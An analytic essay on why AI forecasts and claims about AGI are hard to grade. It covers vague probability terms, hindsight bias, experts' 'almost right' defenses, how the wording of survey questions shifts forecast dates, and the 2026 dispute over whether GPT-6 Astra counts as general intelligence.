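In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined whether people who use such words professionally agree on what they mean. They asked forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service, whose warnings describe the triggering of an avalanche as "possible" or "likely", how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible", "likely" or "very likely". Of the service's 24 forecasters, 19 gave valid answers.

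| Phrase | Lowest answer | Mean | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 2 | 23 | 50 |
| Likely | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| Very likely | 28 | 72 | 90 |

Ten of the 19 forecasters used "likely" for a probability of 50% or less, although most people outside this field use it for something more probable than not. At the extremes, one forecaster's "possible" meant a higher probability than another's "very likely". The forecasters' averages were close to those of the skiers and climbers who use the warnings, so on average the public understood them well. But a climber reads a warning from whichever forecaster was on duty, and that forecaster's usage may be far from the average.

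Ebert and colleagues suggest that the forecasters' low numbers may be reasonable in context. When a mistake can kill, even a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche may seem too high to call "unlikely". The form of the question also mattered, with members of the public giving lower numbers when asked for a number of slopes out of 100 than when asked for a percentage chance. The meaning of "likely" varies with the subject, the stakes and the reader. This could make it hard to compare a warning that an AI catastrophe is "likely" with a forecast that a company is "likely" to release a new model in the spring, even if the same person wrote both.

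*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a test in which 19 language models assigned numbers to 11 probability phrases. The models varied most on "possible", which people also have trouble interpreting precisely, and tended to give the phrases higher probabilities than people do. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies of people to provide a baseline for such comparisons, and gives an average of about 85 percent for "very likely". That average is useful for judging a model, but it cannot show what a particular forecaster meant. Likewise, if someone asks a chatbot to turn a pundit's old prediction into a number, the answer is only one more interpretation.

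Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, studied people who had a reason to prefer one reading to another, unlike the participants in most of these studies. He chose accounting because people in that field often want to reach a particular conclusion. His experiment supported his prediction that such people would assess a probability differently in words than in numbers. Piercey concludes that people can "word-smith" a phrase until it justifies the conclusion they prefer. A commentator whose reputation depends on an old forecast is in a similar position when she explains what she meant by "likely".

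### Remembering a forecast after the outcome

She may also sincerely believe her explanation. In February 1972, President Nixon was about to visit China and planned to visit the Soviet Union in May. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes of one of the trips. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space program. Nobody told the students there would be a second questionnaire.

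Between two weeks and about eight months after making their predictions, 116 of the participants filled in the questionnaire. It asked them to give the same probabilities as before or, if they couldn't remember, the ones they would have given at the time. They then indicated which events they believed had happened.

About two thirds of the students misremembered the probabilities they had given, mostly in the direction of what they thought had happened. The effect was stronger for events they believed had occurred, where about three quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not occurred, only 57 percent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance. The bias also seemed more common after a longer delay. For events they believed had happened, 67 percent of students showed it after two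 weeks and 84 percent after several months, though these were different groups of students and some were judging different trips.

According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an event a 50 percent chance later remembered giving it a little over 70 percent if they thought it had happened, and a little under 40 percent if they thought it had not. *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) credits this study and a related one by Fischhoff with starting research on hindsight bias. The effect also occurs with factual questions. Blank and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which people learned the answers to questions such as where the story of Aladdin comes from, and then remembered having been surer of the right answer than they had been.

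Misremembering forecasts makes it harder to learn from experience. The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but they had underestimated some unlikely events. As far as they knew, one in ten of the events they had called impossible happened. But they remembered rating almost none of the events that occurred as unlikely, so they had little reason to think they had been overconfident. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of a person who assigns an event a 30 percent chance, is unprepared when it happens and remembers having said 50 percent. She resolves to be ready for 50 percent events in future, and is unprepared again when the next 30 percent event happens.

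Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes experiments in which Fischhoff told people to ignore what they knew about the outcome. They could not, but they believed that they had. Making a forecast beforehand doesn't help much either. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have said before the trips. Over 60 percent of them showed the bias, a share similar to that among students who had made numerical predictions. The comparison is rough, because Fischhoff and Beyth had to guess these students' original views from the answers of others. But it suggests that forecasters need to go back and look at what they predicted. *Hindsight bias*, a forum essay, recommends writing predictions down in advance.

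### Why a vague forecast leaves memory more room

Among the 15 outcomes of each trip, the bias was strongest for those that students had originally given a middling probability. A student who gave an event a 50 percent chance can later remember a much higher or lower figure, but if she gave it 2 percent and it didn't happen, she has little room to remember a lower one.

People can correct a drifting memory of a forecast by looking it up if they wrote down a number. Suppose Ana writes that there is a 50 percent chance that robots will carry at least 5 percent of the city's parcels in three years. If they do, she may remember having said 70 percent, but she can check her notebook and see that she said 50. Now suppose she writes instead that robots "could well become common". Three years later, she remembers having been fairly confident and having meant by "common" that robots would be a familiar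 sight downtown. Nothing in her notebook contradicts either memory. The same can happen with Ben's note that robots would "probably remain a novelty".

This goes beyond what Fischhoff and Beyth tested, since they asked only for numbers, and mostly about events that were easy to define. But their students still often disagreed with each other and with press reports about which events had happened. In 8 percent of their answers, they said an event had happened without being publicized. If people disagree about whether two governments reached an agreement, they are unlikely to agree more often about whether "transformative AI" has arrived.

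Some of what looks like hindsight bias has an innocent explanation. A person who gives an event a 50 percent chance and then sees it happen should often conclude that it was more probable than she thought. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If two of the first four balls drawn are blue and the fifth is blue too, one should raise one's estimate of the share of blue balls, but it would be a mistake to believe that one had held the higher estimate all along.

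### "I was almost right"

When a precise, recorded forecast fails, the forecaster cannot defend it by misremembering what she predicted, but she can still deny that the outcome is much evidence about her understanding. Tetlock and colleagues (1998) studied this defense in professional observers of world politics in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly went another way.

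In their first study, the researchers found that experts tended to reject close-call claims about the past when those claims threatened their preferred account of history. An expert who thinks that great events have deep causes, for example, has reason to dislike the idea that a small accident could have changed everything. The researchers called this reaction the "I-was-not-almost-wrong" defense. The second study examined close-call claims about the experts' own forecasts of what would happen if certain conditions held. Here experts embraced close calls that protected a forecast from refutation, arguing that they had been almost right because the predicted event had nearly occurred.

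The paper reports both reactions among experts in general, but they were strongest in those who scored high on a combined measure of need for closure and simplicity, meaning that they disliked open questions and preferred explanations built on a few principles. The difference between the two studies is awkward for the experts. Someone who believes that history has many near misses, or hardly any, can apply that belief whether or not a case supports their views, but these experts as a group found near misses believable when doing so helped their views.

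Tetlock listed more defenses in his later book *Expert Political Judgment*, including claims that the forecast was only off on timing and that the forecaster had bad luck. Herbert Simon used the timing defense for his chess forecast.

### When the excuse is true

Any of these defenses can be correct. For example, an expert who said in 1988 that hard-line Communists would be running the Soviet Union in 1992 could point to August 1991, when hard-liners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but a historian with no forecast to protect might agree that it could have succeeded. If the expert refused to accept it as a near miss, she would be ignoring evidence. Tetlock and colleagues accept that one observer may see a willingness to entertain close calls as open-mindedness, while another may see it as an excuse.

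It helps to ask what the forecaster would have to show in each case and whether she could have shown it before she knew the result.

| Defense | When it is sound | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "It almost happened" | A specific accident got in the way | Evidence of the accident, and a willingness to accept near misses that hurt her own side |
| "I was off on timing" | The causes she named are still at work | A new date, and a reason for the delay that implies something checkable |
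| "I had bad luck" | She gave the outcome a real chance | Stated probabilities for many forecasts, with about the right number of failures |

Whether it matters that a forecast was wrong only about timing also depends on what people wanted the forecast for. If a government retrains a million drivers because experts expect self-driving trucks within five years, and the trucks arrive after thirty, most of those drivers will have retired. The experts were right that the technology would arrive, but the decision to retrain the drivers depended on the date, which they got wrong.

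Bad luck is the easiest of the three to check, if the forecasts used numbers. One failure proves little. A forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 80 percent should expect about two failures. If her probabilities were right, five or more would occur only about 3 percent of the time, so bad luck would be a poor explanation. This calculation is impossible if she said "likely" instead of 80 percent. Five failures out of ten would look bad under the IPCC's definition of "likely", but normal under the meaning the average Scottish avalanche forecaster gives it.

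### From diplomacy to AI

No AI forecasters graded their own forecasts in these studies. The Israeli students had no reputation at stake, and the readers in the climate research were interpreting other people's sentences. Tetlock's experts come closest, because they were professionals with views to defend, but their subject was politics. We can only infer that people who write about AI behave in the same way, and there are reasons to expect some differences.

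Much of the argument about AI takes place online, where posts are dated and opponents keep screenshots. These records should make it harder to misremember a numerical forecast in public than it was for students who had handed in their questionnaires. They help much less when a forecast has no number, because a screenshot of the word "soon" doesn't show what the author meant by it.

However, AI forecasters often wait longer for an outcome than the students who made predictions about Nixon's trips. Someone who makes a forecast about the end of the decade has years to forget what they said. If the bias grows with time, as the Israeli results suggest, a study lasting a few months may understate it. AI forecasters also know what their field thinks of people who were wrong, so they have a motive to misremember their forecasts, which the students did not have.

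A researcher could test directly whether hindsight helps explain why both sides claim to be right. AI forecasters would make a prediction in their own words, then privately record what each loose term means and how probable the event is. After the date had passed, they would try to recall those notes before seeing them again. If forecasters on both sides remembered their definitions as closer to the outcome than they had been, hindsight would account for some of the disputes. If they remembered accurately and still claimed victory, the cause would have to be how they argue.

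## Surveys and forecasting questions in which the definition moves the date

The effect of a definition on a forecast is easier to measure before the outcome than after it, because a researcher can ask two similar groups different versions of a question and compare the dates they give.

### Every task or every occupation

In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The group asked some researchers, chosen at random, when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" and others when they expected "full automation of labor".

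The first phrase meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second meant that every occupation had become fully automatable, and an occupation counted as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". In both versions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

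The 1,714 researchers who answered about machines doing every task gave even odds by 2047, while the 774 who answered about every occupation gave even odds only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues calculated the dates by fitting a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

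The same gap appeared in both earlier rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which 352 researchers took part. When the question asked about occupations, the forecast was 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task, 50 percent by | Every occupation, 50 percent by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
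| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Even the direction in which opinion moved depends on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers barely changed their forecast for tasks but put the automation of occupations about 26 years later. In 2024, two columnists could have cited the same paper, one to say that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people by mid-century and the other to say that they expect some jobs to be safe into the next century.

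Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two phrases describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently because of how somebody put the question. But they also list ways in which the two versions differed:

- Only the task version asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents who got the occupation version first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
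- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

The last two are differences in how people read the wording, like Ana and Ben's over "common". The first two are not, so different readings can't explain all 69 years. The gap is also much smaller at lower probabilities. Researchers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

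Changing how the question is asked can also move the date, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For the task version, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. Different readings of "every task" can't explain that gap, which suggests that people don't have a settled date in mind for a survey to record.

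The 2023 survey appears to be the latest that AI Impacts has published, and AI has changed so much since then that the forecast dates are mainly of historical interest. The gap between those dates is still the best available evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the question.

### What counts as general on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, has two questions on when general AI will arrive. Both require a single system to pass every test on a list. Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

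| Ability | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chat programs | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data; 90 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to | At least 75 percent in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90 percent on average |
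| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Programming | None | 90 percent of a set of interview-level problems on the first try |

In October 2026, Metaculus forecast weakly general AI for September 3, 2027 and general AI for November 8, 2030, so the longer list of requirements for general AI added a little over three years. By December 5, the forecast for general AI had moved earlier, to April 29, 2030. The uncertainty was large compared with the gap between the two forecasts. In October, the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

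The two forecasts have moved differently. In late October 2025, the forecast was October 17, 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. Over the next year, the date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier. The date for weakly general AI moved later, with Metaculus showing June 2028 in June 2026, and then returned to within about six weeks of its starting date.

A date this close has less room to move earlier, and it may also depend on things other than what AI can do. Somebody has to run the tests and announce the result, and a company that trains its models on much of the internet has little reason to build one that has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. The forecast is a guess about when one system will have passed this particular list, even when people quote it as the date of "weak AGI". According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts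 human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. That month has passed, and the question is still open.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market, copies the criteria of the harder Metaculus question and has shown an expected year of 2036. This may differ from the Metaculus date partly because Manifold reports an average, which a few very late dates can move years later, while Metaculus uses a median, the date with half the probability on each side.

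People can also accept that a system has met every criterion and still refuse to call it AGI. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a Manifold market, resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. He worried that a rigid model could pass the tests without being able to develop new abilities for itself. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76 percent, but only a handful of people traded, so the number means little.

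### A milestone with a panel for a judge

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

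This is about as explicit as definitions of AGI get, but a footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which makes the threshold the best person instead of the 90th percentile.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80 percent. Panelists then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The median expert said 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

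Headlines tend to omit the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. If an expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, then her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40 percent. She would reach even odds around the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person, but accounting for the assumption moves the date by several years even though the definition stays the same.

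Most AGI predictions don't say who will decide whether AGI has arrived. Naming the panel as judge settles that, but it also makes the question partly about other people. A panelist who is sure that the system will exist by 2045, but expects her colleagues not to admit it until 2050, should answer 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, originally reported some answers as plain probabilities, though the question had asked what panelists would say. A respondent who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 30 percent even though she sees no chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the post after readers objected.

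Suppose that by 2050 software outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers at an affordable price, but no robot can wire a new house. Most of the panel might agree that AGI exists. By the AI Impacts definition, high-level machine intelligence would not have arrived, because the definition covers every task, including wiring a house. Someone who predicted "human-level AI by 2050" and someone who denied it could each cite a respectable survey's definition and claim to have been right.

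A harder milestone doesn't always get a later date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions an earlier group of forecasters whose median date for AI "better than humans at every cognitive task" was 2030. This looks harder than the panel's milestone, which allows the system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks, yet the date is 20 years earlier. The panel's definition also included a cost limit and a vote, and the surveys took place at different times. But the wording alone should make the date for the harder milestone later, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered. The AI Futures Project calls that group's timelines "fairly aggressive".

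Anyone who plots such dates on one chart has to decide which definitions are similar enough to compare. FutureSearch tracked how several AI forecasters changed their dates, using a single definition for all of them: machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. It conceded that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

### The same question for different people

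The AI Impacts survey put differently worded questions to the same kind of respondent. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) instead put mostly the same questions to two different groups in August 2026, US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part. Respondents said when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not anyone would use it that way.

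The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030.

The two groups agreed about the present, which suggests that they understood the scale in much the same way and expect different things to happen. If their dispute were mainly about words, they should also have disagreed about today's systems, because someone with a stricter idea of what it takes to match a professional ought to apply it now as well as in 2030.

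The argument is weaker for the Nobel item than for the emails. People agree on what an email is, but they may differ about what makes a discovery Nobel-level and how much of it the AI has to do. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two developers of an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a generous respondent might already count that. The question about one's own work has a different weakness. A programmer at Anthropic and a nurse in Ohio answer the same question about different jobs, so they could give different answers and both be right.

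Some of the gap may come from experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of the staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore doubt that the groups hold different theories of the labor market.

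The 39 percent figure excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 percent depending on the question. With them included, about 31 to 34 percent of the adults asked said they expected such a discovery to be possible by 2030. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the polling firm repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the figure was 44 percent. These differences are far too small to account for the 52-point gap.

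### How much of the disagreement is verbal

These surveys suggest that the disagreement about AI dates is only partly verbal by Chalmers' test, because agreeing on definitions would remove some of it but leave a good deal of it.

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions, and it shows most clearly in a question with almost no vague terms. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, on a benchmark run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Different meanings of "general" can't explain the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public, though members of the public may know little about the benchmark.

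The AI Impacts survey gave every respondent a fairly careful definition, yet similar people gave dates decades apart for two events that are nearly the same. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers who disagree about dates are merely using different definitions. Some respondents may have read the words differently, but others may have had no firm view until the question's wording influenced their answer. A better definition would make this second group's forecasts easier to grade, but no better founded.

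The researchers seemed fairly relaxed about their differences. Individual forecasts for the date of high-level machine intelligence varied widely, but of the 671 researchers who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about that date, only 10 percent said "a lot".

A survey that assigns different wordings at random can show how the wording affects the average answer. But these samples don't represent everyone they seem to. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and the US adults came from an opt-in online panel. Anthropic's employees may expect rapid progress because they see more of it, because people who expect it apply to work there, or because their careers depend on it, and it is impossible to tell which from their answers.

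Forecasters who agree with each other can still be wrong. Their accuracy has to be checked against the results, which may come slowly for the Nobel question. Nobel committees often wait decades before they honor a discovery, so in 2030 people will have to judge for themselves whether an AI system has made one that deserves the prize.

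## Claims that general intelligence has or has not arrived

Researchers and executives have said several times since 2023 that AGI has arrived, and critics looking at much the same systems have replied that it has not. They disagree partly about what the systems can do and partly about what "general" means, since the word has at least five definitions in current use.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Later versions of this definition differ. Fortune (2025) described a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which excludes manual work and only requires the system to match people. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, changed "most" economically valuable work to *all*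 of it. Software that outperforms people at 60 percent of office tasks but can't do manual work would meet Fortune's definition and fail Forlini's. Whether it met the charter's would depend on how much of the economy's work is office work.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, require a generally intelligent system to have real ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but they allow it to make mistakes and have gaps, as people do. One group of forecasters in the previous section used a stricter definition that covers *every* cognitive task, so a system that can't do one of them doesn't qualify.

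Other researchers care more about how a system learns. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. In his view, it would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of general intelligence that scores a model by comparing its mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult. Kahn reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August of that year, scored roughly 57 percent.

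Much of the argument in late 2026 concerned GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model released on September 3. Astra operates a computer as a person does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and engineering software. According to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, at about 40 minutes per task. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* found that Astra could learn during a session but lost what it had learned when the session ended, and that it still needed close supervision.

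| Definition | Do current systems satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work | Doubtful: Astra does many kinds of computer work, but under supervision, and much paid work is physical |
| Broad and deep ability, without perfection | Yes, according to Chen and colleagues, who judged models older than Astra |
| Better than people at every cognitive task | No: people remember the next day what they learned, and by Forrester's account Astra does not |
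| Learns from as little as a person does | No: language models train on far more text than anybody could read |
| Matches a well-educated adult on a scored set of abilities | Not in 2025, when GPT-5 scored roughly 57 percent |

Two people who agree on every entry in the right-hand column can therefore still disagree about whether AGI exists.

### "We got AGI when we started to have language"

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, reasoning that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In explaining the idea to Musser, Agüera y Arcas distinguished how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. They were trained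 only to predict the next word, but to do that well they had to pick up a good deal of knowledge about the world, so people could ask them almost anything.

The novelist Robin Sloan made a similar case in January 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that language models differ from landmark systems of earlier decades, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which each served one purpose.

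By this reading AGI arrived years ago, and nothing about Astra affects whether that is true. The reading seems lax compared with the surveys, whose respondents estimated when machines would outperform people. But it wasn't invented to claim an early win. Ben Goertzel, who helped found AGI research in the lean years of the 1990s, also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". If generality doesn't require human-level skill, a general system can still be rather bad at most things.

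### The exchange in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, made a stronger claim in February. They held that current models are general and also reach the level people have in mind when they call each other intelligent. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence. The commentary sets aside the view that nobody has it.
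2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. No individual is free of error or good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine.
4. Current models do at least as well as many people whom we credit with general intelligence.
5. By the same standard, the models have it too.

Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence, which Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, which Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. In a study from March 2025, judges chatting by text identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The next level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific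 discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

In their commentary, Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to a human with the same supposed defect. Models make things up, but people also confidently assert false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They answer the objection that models learn inefficiently by noting that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as someone who reached it in one. They respond to the complaint that models do not set their own goals by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, who also spoke only when asked.

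Philosophers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the commentary defines AGI as software able to handle "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can, which makes humans the standard, yet it accuses critics of bias toward humans when they point to human tasks that involve moving a body. Tim Maudlin argued against judging intelligence by behavior at all. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent, so it matters how a system arrives at its answers. Another commenter pointed out that a model's errors are hard to predict, whereas a professor can usually tell you the limits of her knowledge.

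Story's objection is the most damaging because it shows that the commentary changes its interpretation partway through. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, but that would narrow their claim. The chess example has a similar limit. It works if general intelligence means the skill a system ends up with, but Bach means the ability to acquire skills, and by his definition the faster learner has more general intelligence.

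The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the human behavior researcher Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* the same month. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining the term. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. High test scores don't establish such competence, because companies can train models on the tests or on very similar material.

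They also argue that equal results can hide different abilities. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. More recently, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed, but people withheld judgment when they had little evidence, while the models stayed confident. This is decent evidence that models judge differently, but it counts against Chen and colleagues only if general intelligence depends on how one reaches an answer, which they deny.

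The economic evidence in the reply is harder to interpret. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. They object to defining AGI in economic terms, so they must intend these figures as indirect evidence, assuming that a truly general system would make firms a lot of money. But firms are slow to adopt new tools, so one would expect a small effect so far even if AI were general.

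Part of the reply was soon out of date. In February it said that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that their proofs of open problems in mathematics mostly recombined known techniques. By September, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The reply also said that models lack lasting goals and rely on people to set their tasks. Those points don't depend on mathematics, and Chen and colleagues had already largely conceded them.

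Both sides accept that models write fluently, score well on difficult tests, make strange mistakes and act when prompted. They disagree about whether a system needs its own goals, steady reliability and the right inner workings to count as general, which is a verbal dispute by Chalmers' test. They also disagree about how well models handle problems unlike those they trained on. This dispute is factual, and a good test of unfamiliar problems should favor one side. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call models brittle outside curated tests, while Chen and colleagues see flexible competence.

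### Astra and the unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at such a test, in which a model has to work out what to do in games it has not seen before. According to Forrester, the best models scored about 1 percent six months before Astra. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the harness supplied by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own. A harness is the software that passes a model its task and can help it keep track of what it has done. OpenAI's version improved Astra's memory.

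Both results are far above 1 percent, and they weaken the claim that models can't handle anything new. But a believer in Astra can cite the 99.9 percent, while a doubter can cite the 62.7 percent and credit the difference to the harness. Franzen adds that in August the chipmaker Nvidia had reported 100 percent on the test's public games with its own architecture, which shows how much the score depends on the system around the model. None of the definitions in the table settles whether to judge the model alone or together with that system.

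OpenAI did not settle the question either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, telling reporters at the launch that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. He told Forlini and other reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reasonable to call Astra the first such model if one wanted to. He said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces.

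Journalists summed up the same launch differently. Franzen wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI is not officially calling it AGI. Gizmodo wrote that the company had come about as close as it could to declaring AGI without doing so. OpenAI can later say that it never declared AGI if Astra's reputation fades, or cite its president's public statements from the time if Astra comes to look like a turning point.

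### Huang's declarations

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has been less cautious. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Fridman asked Huang when this would be possible and suggested a range of five to 20 years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last forever, so it could collapse soon afterwards.

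Fridman's question was unusually precise, with an event and a threshold. Huang answered yes, using an interpretation he chose during the conversation, under which a brief success is enough. Fortune notes that few AI researchers accept the definition, since building a successful company may not require the full range of human mental skills. Even by that definition, Huang was judging what AI could do and did not name a company it had built. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he mentioned the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and said that AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia.

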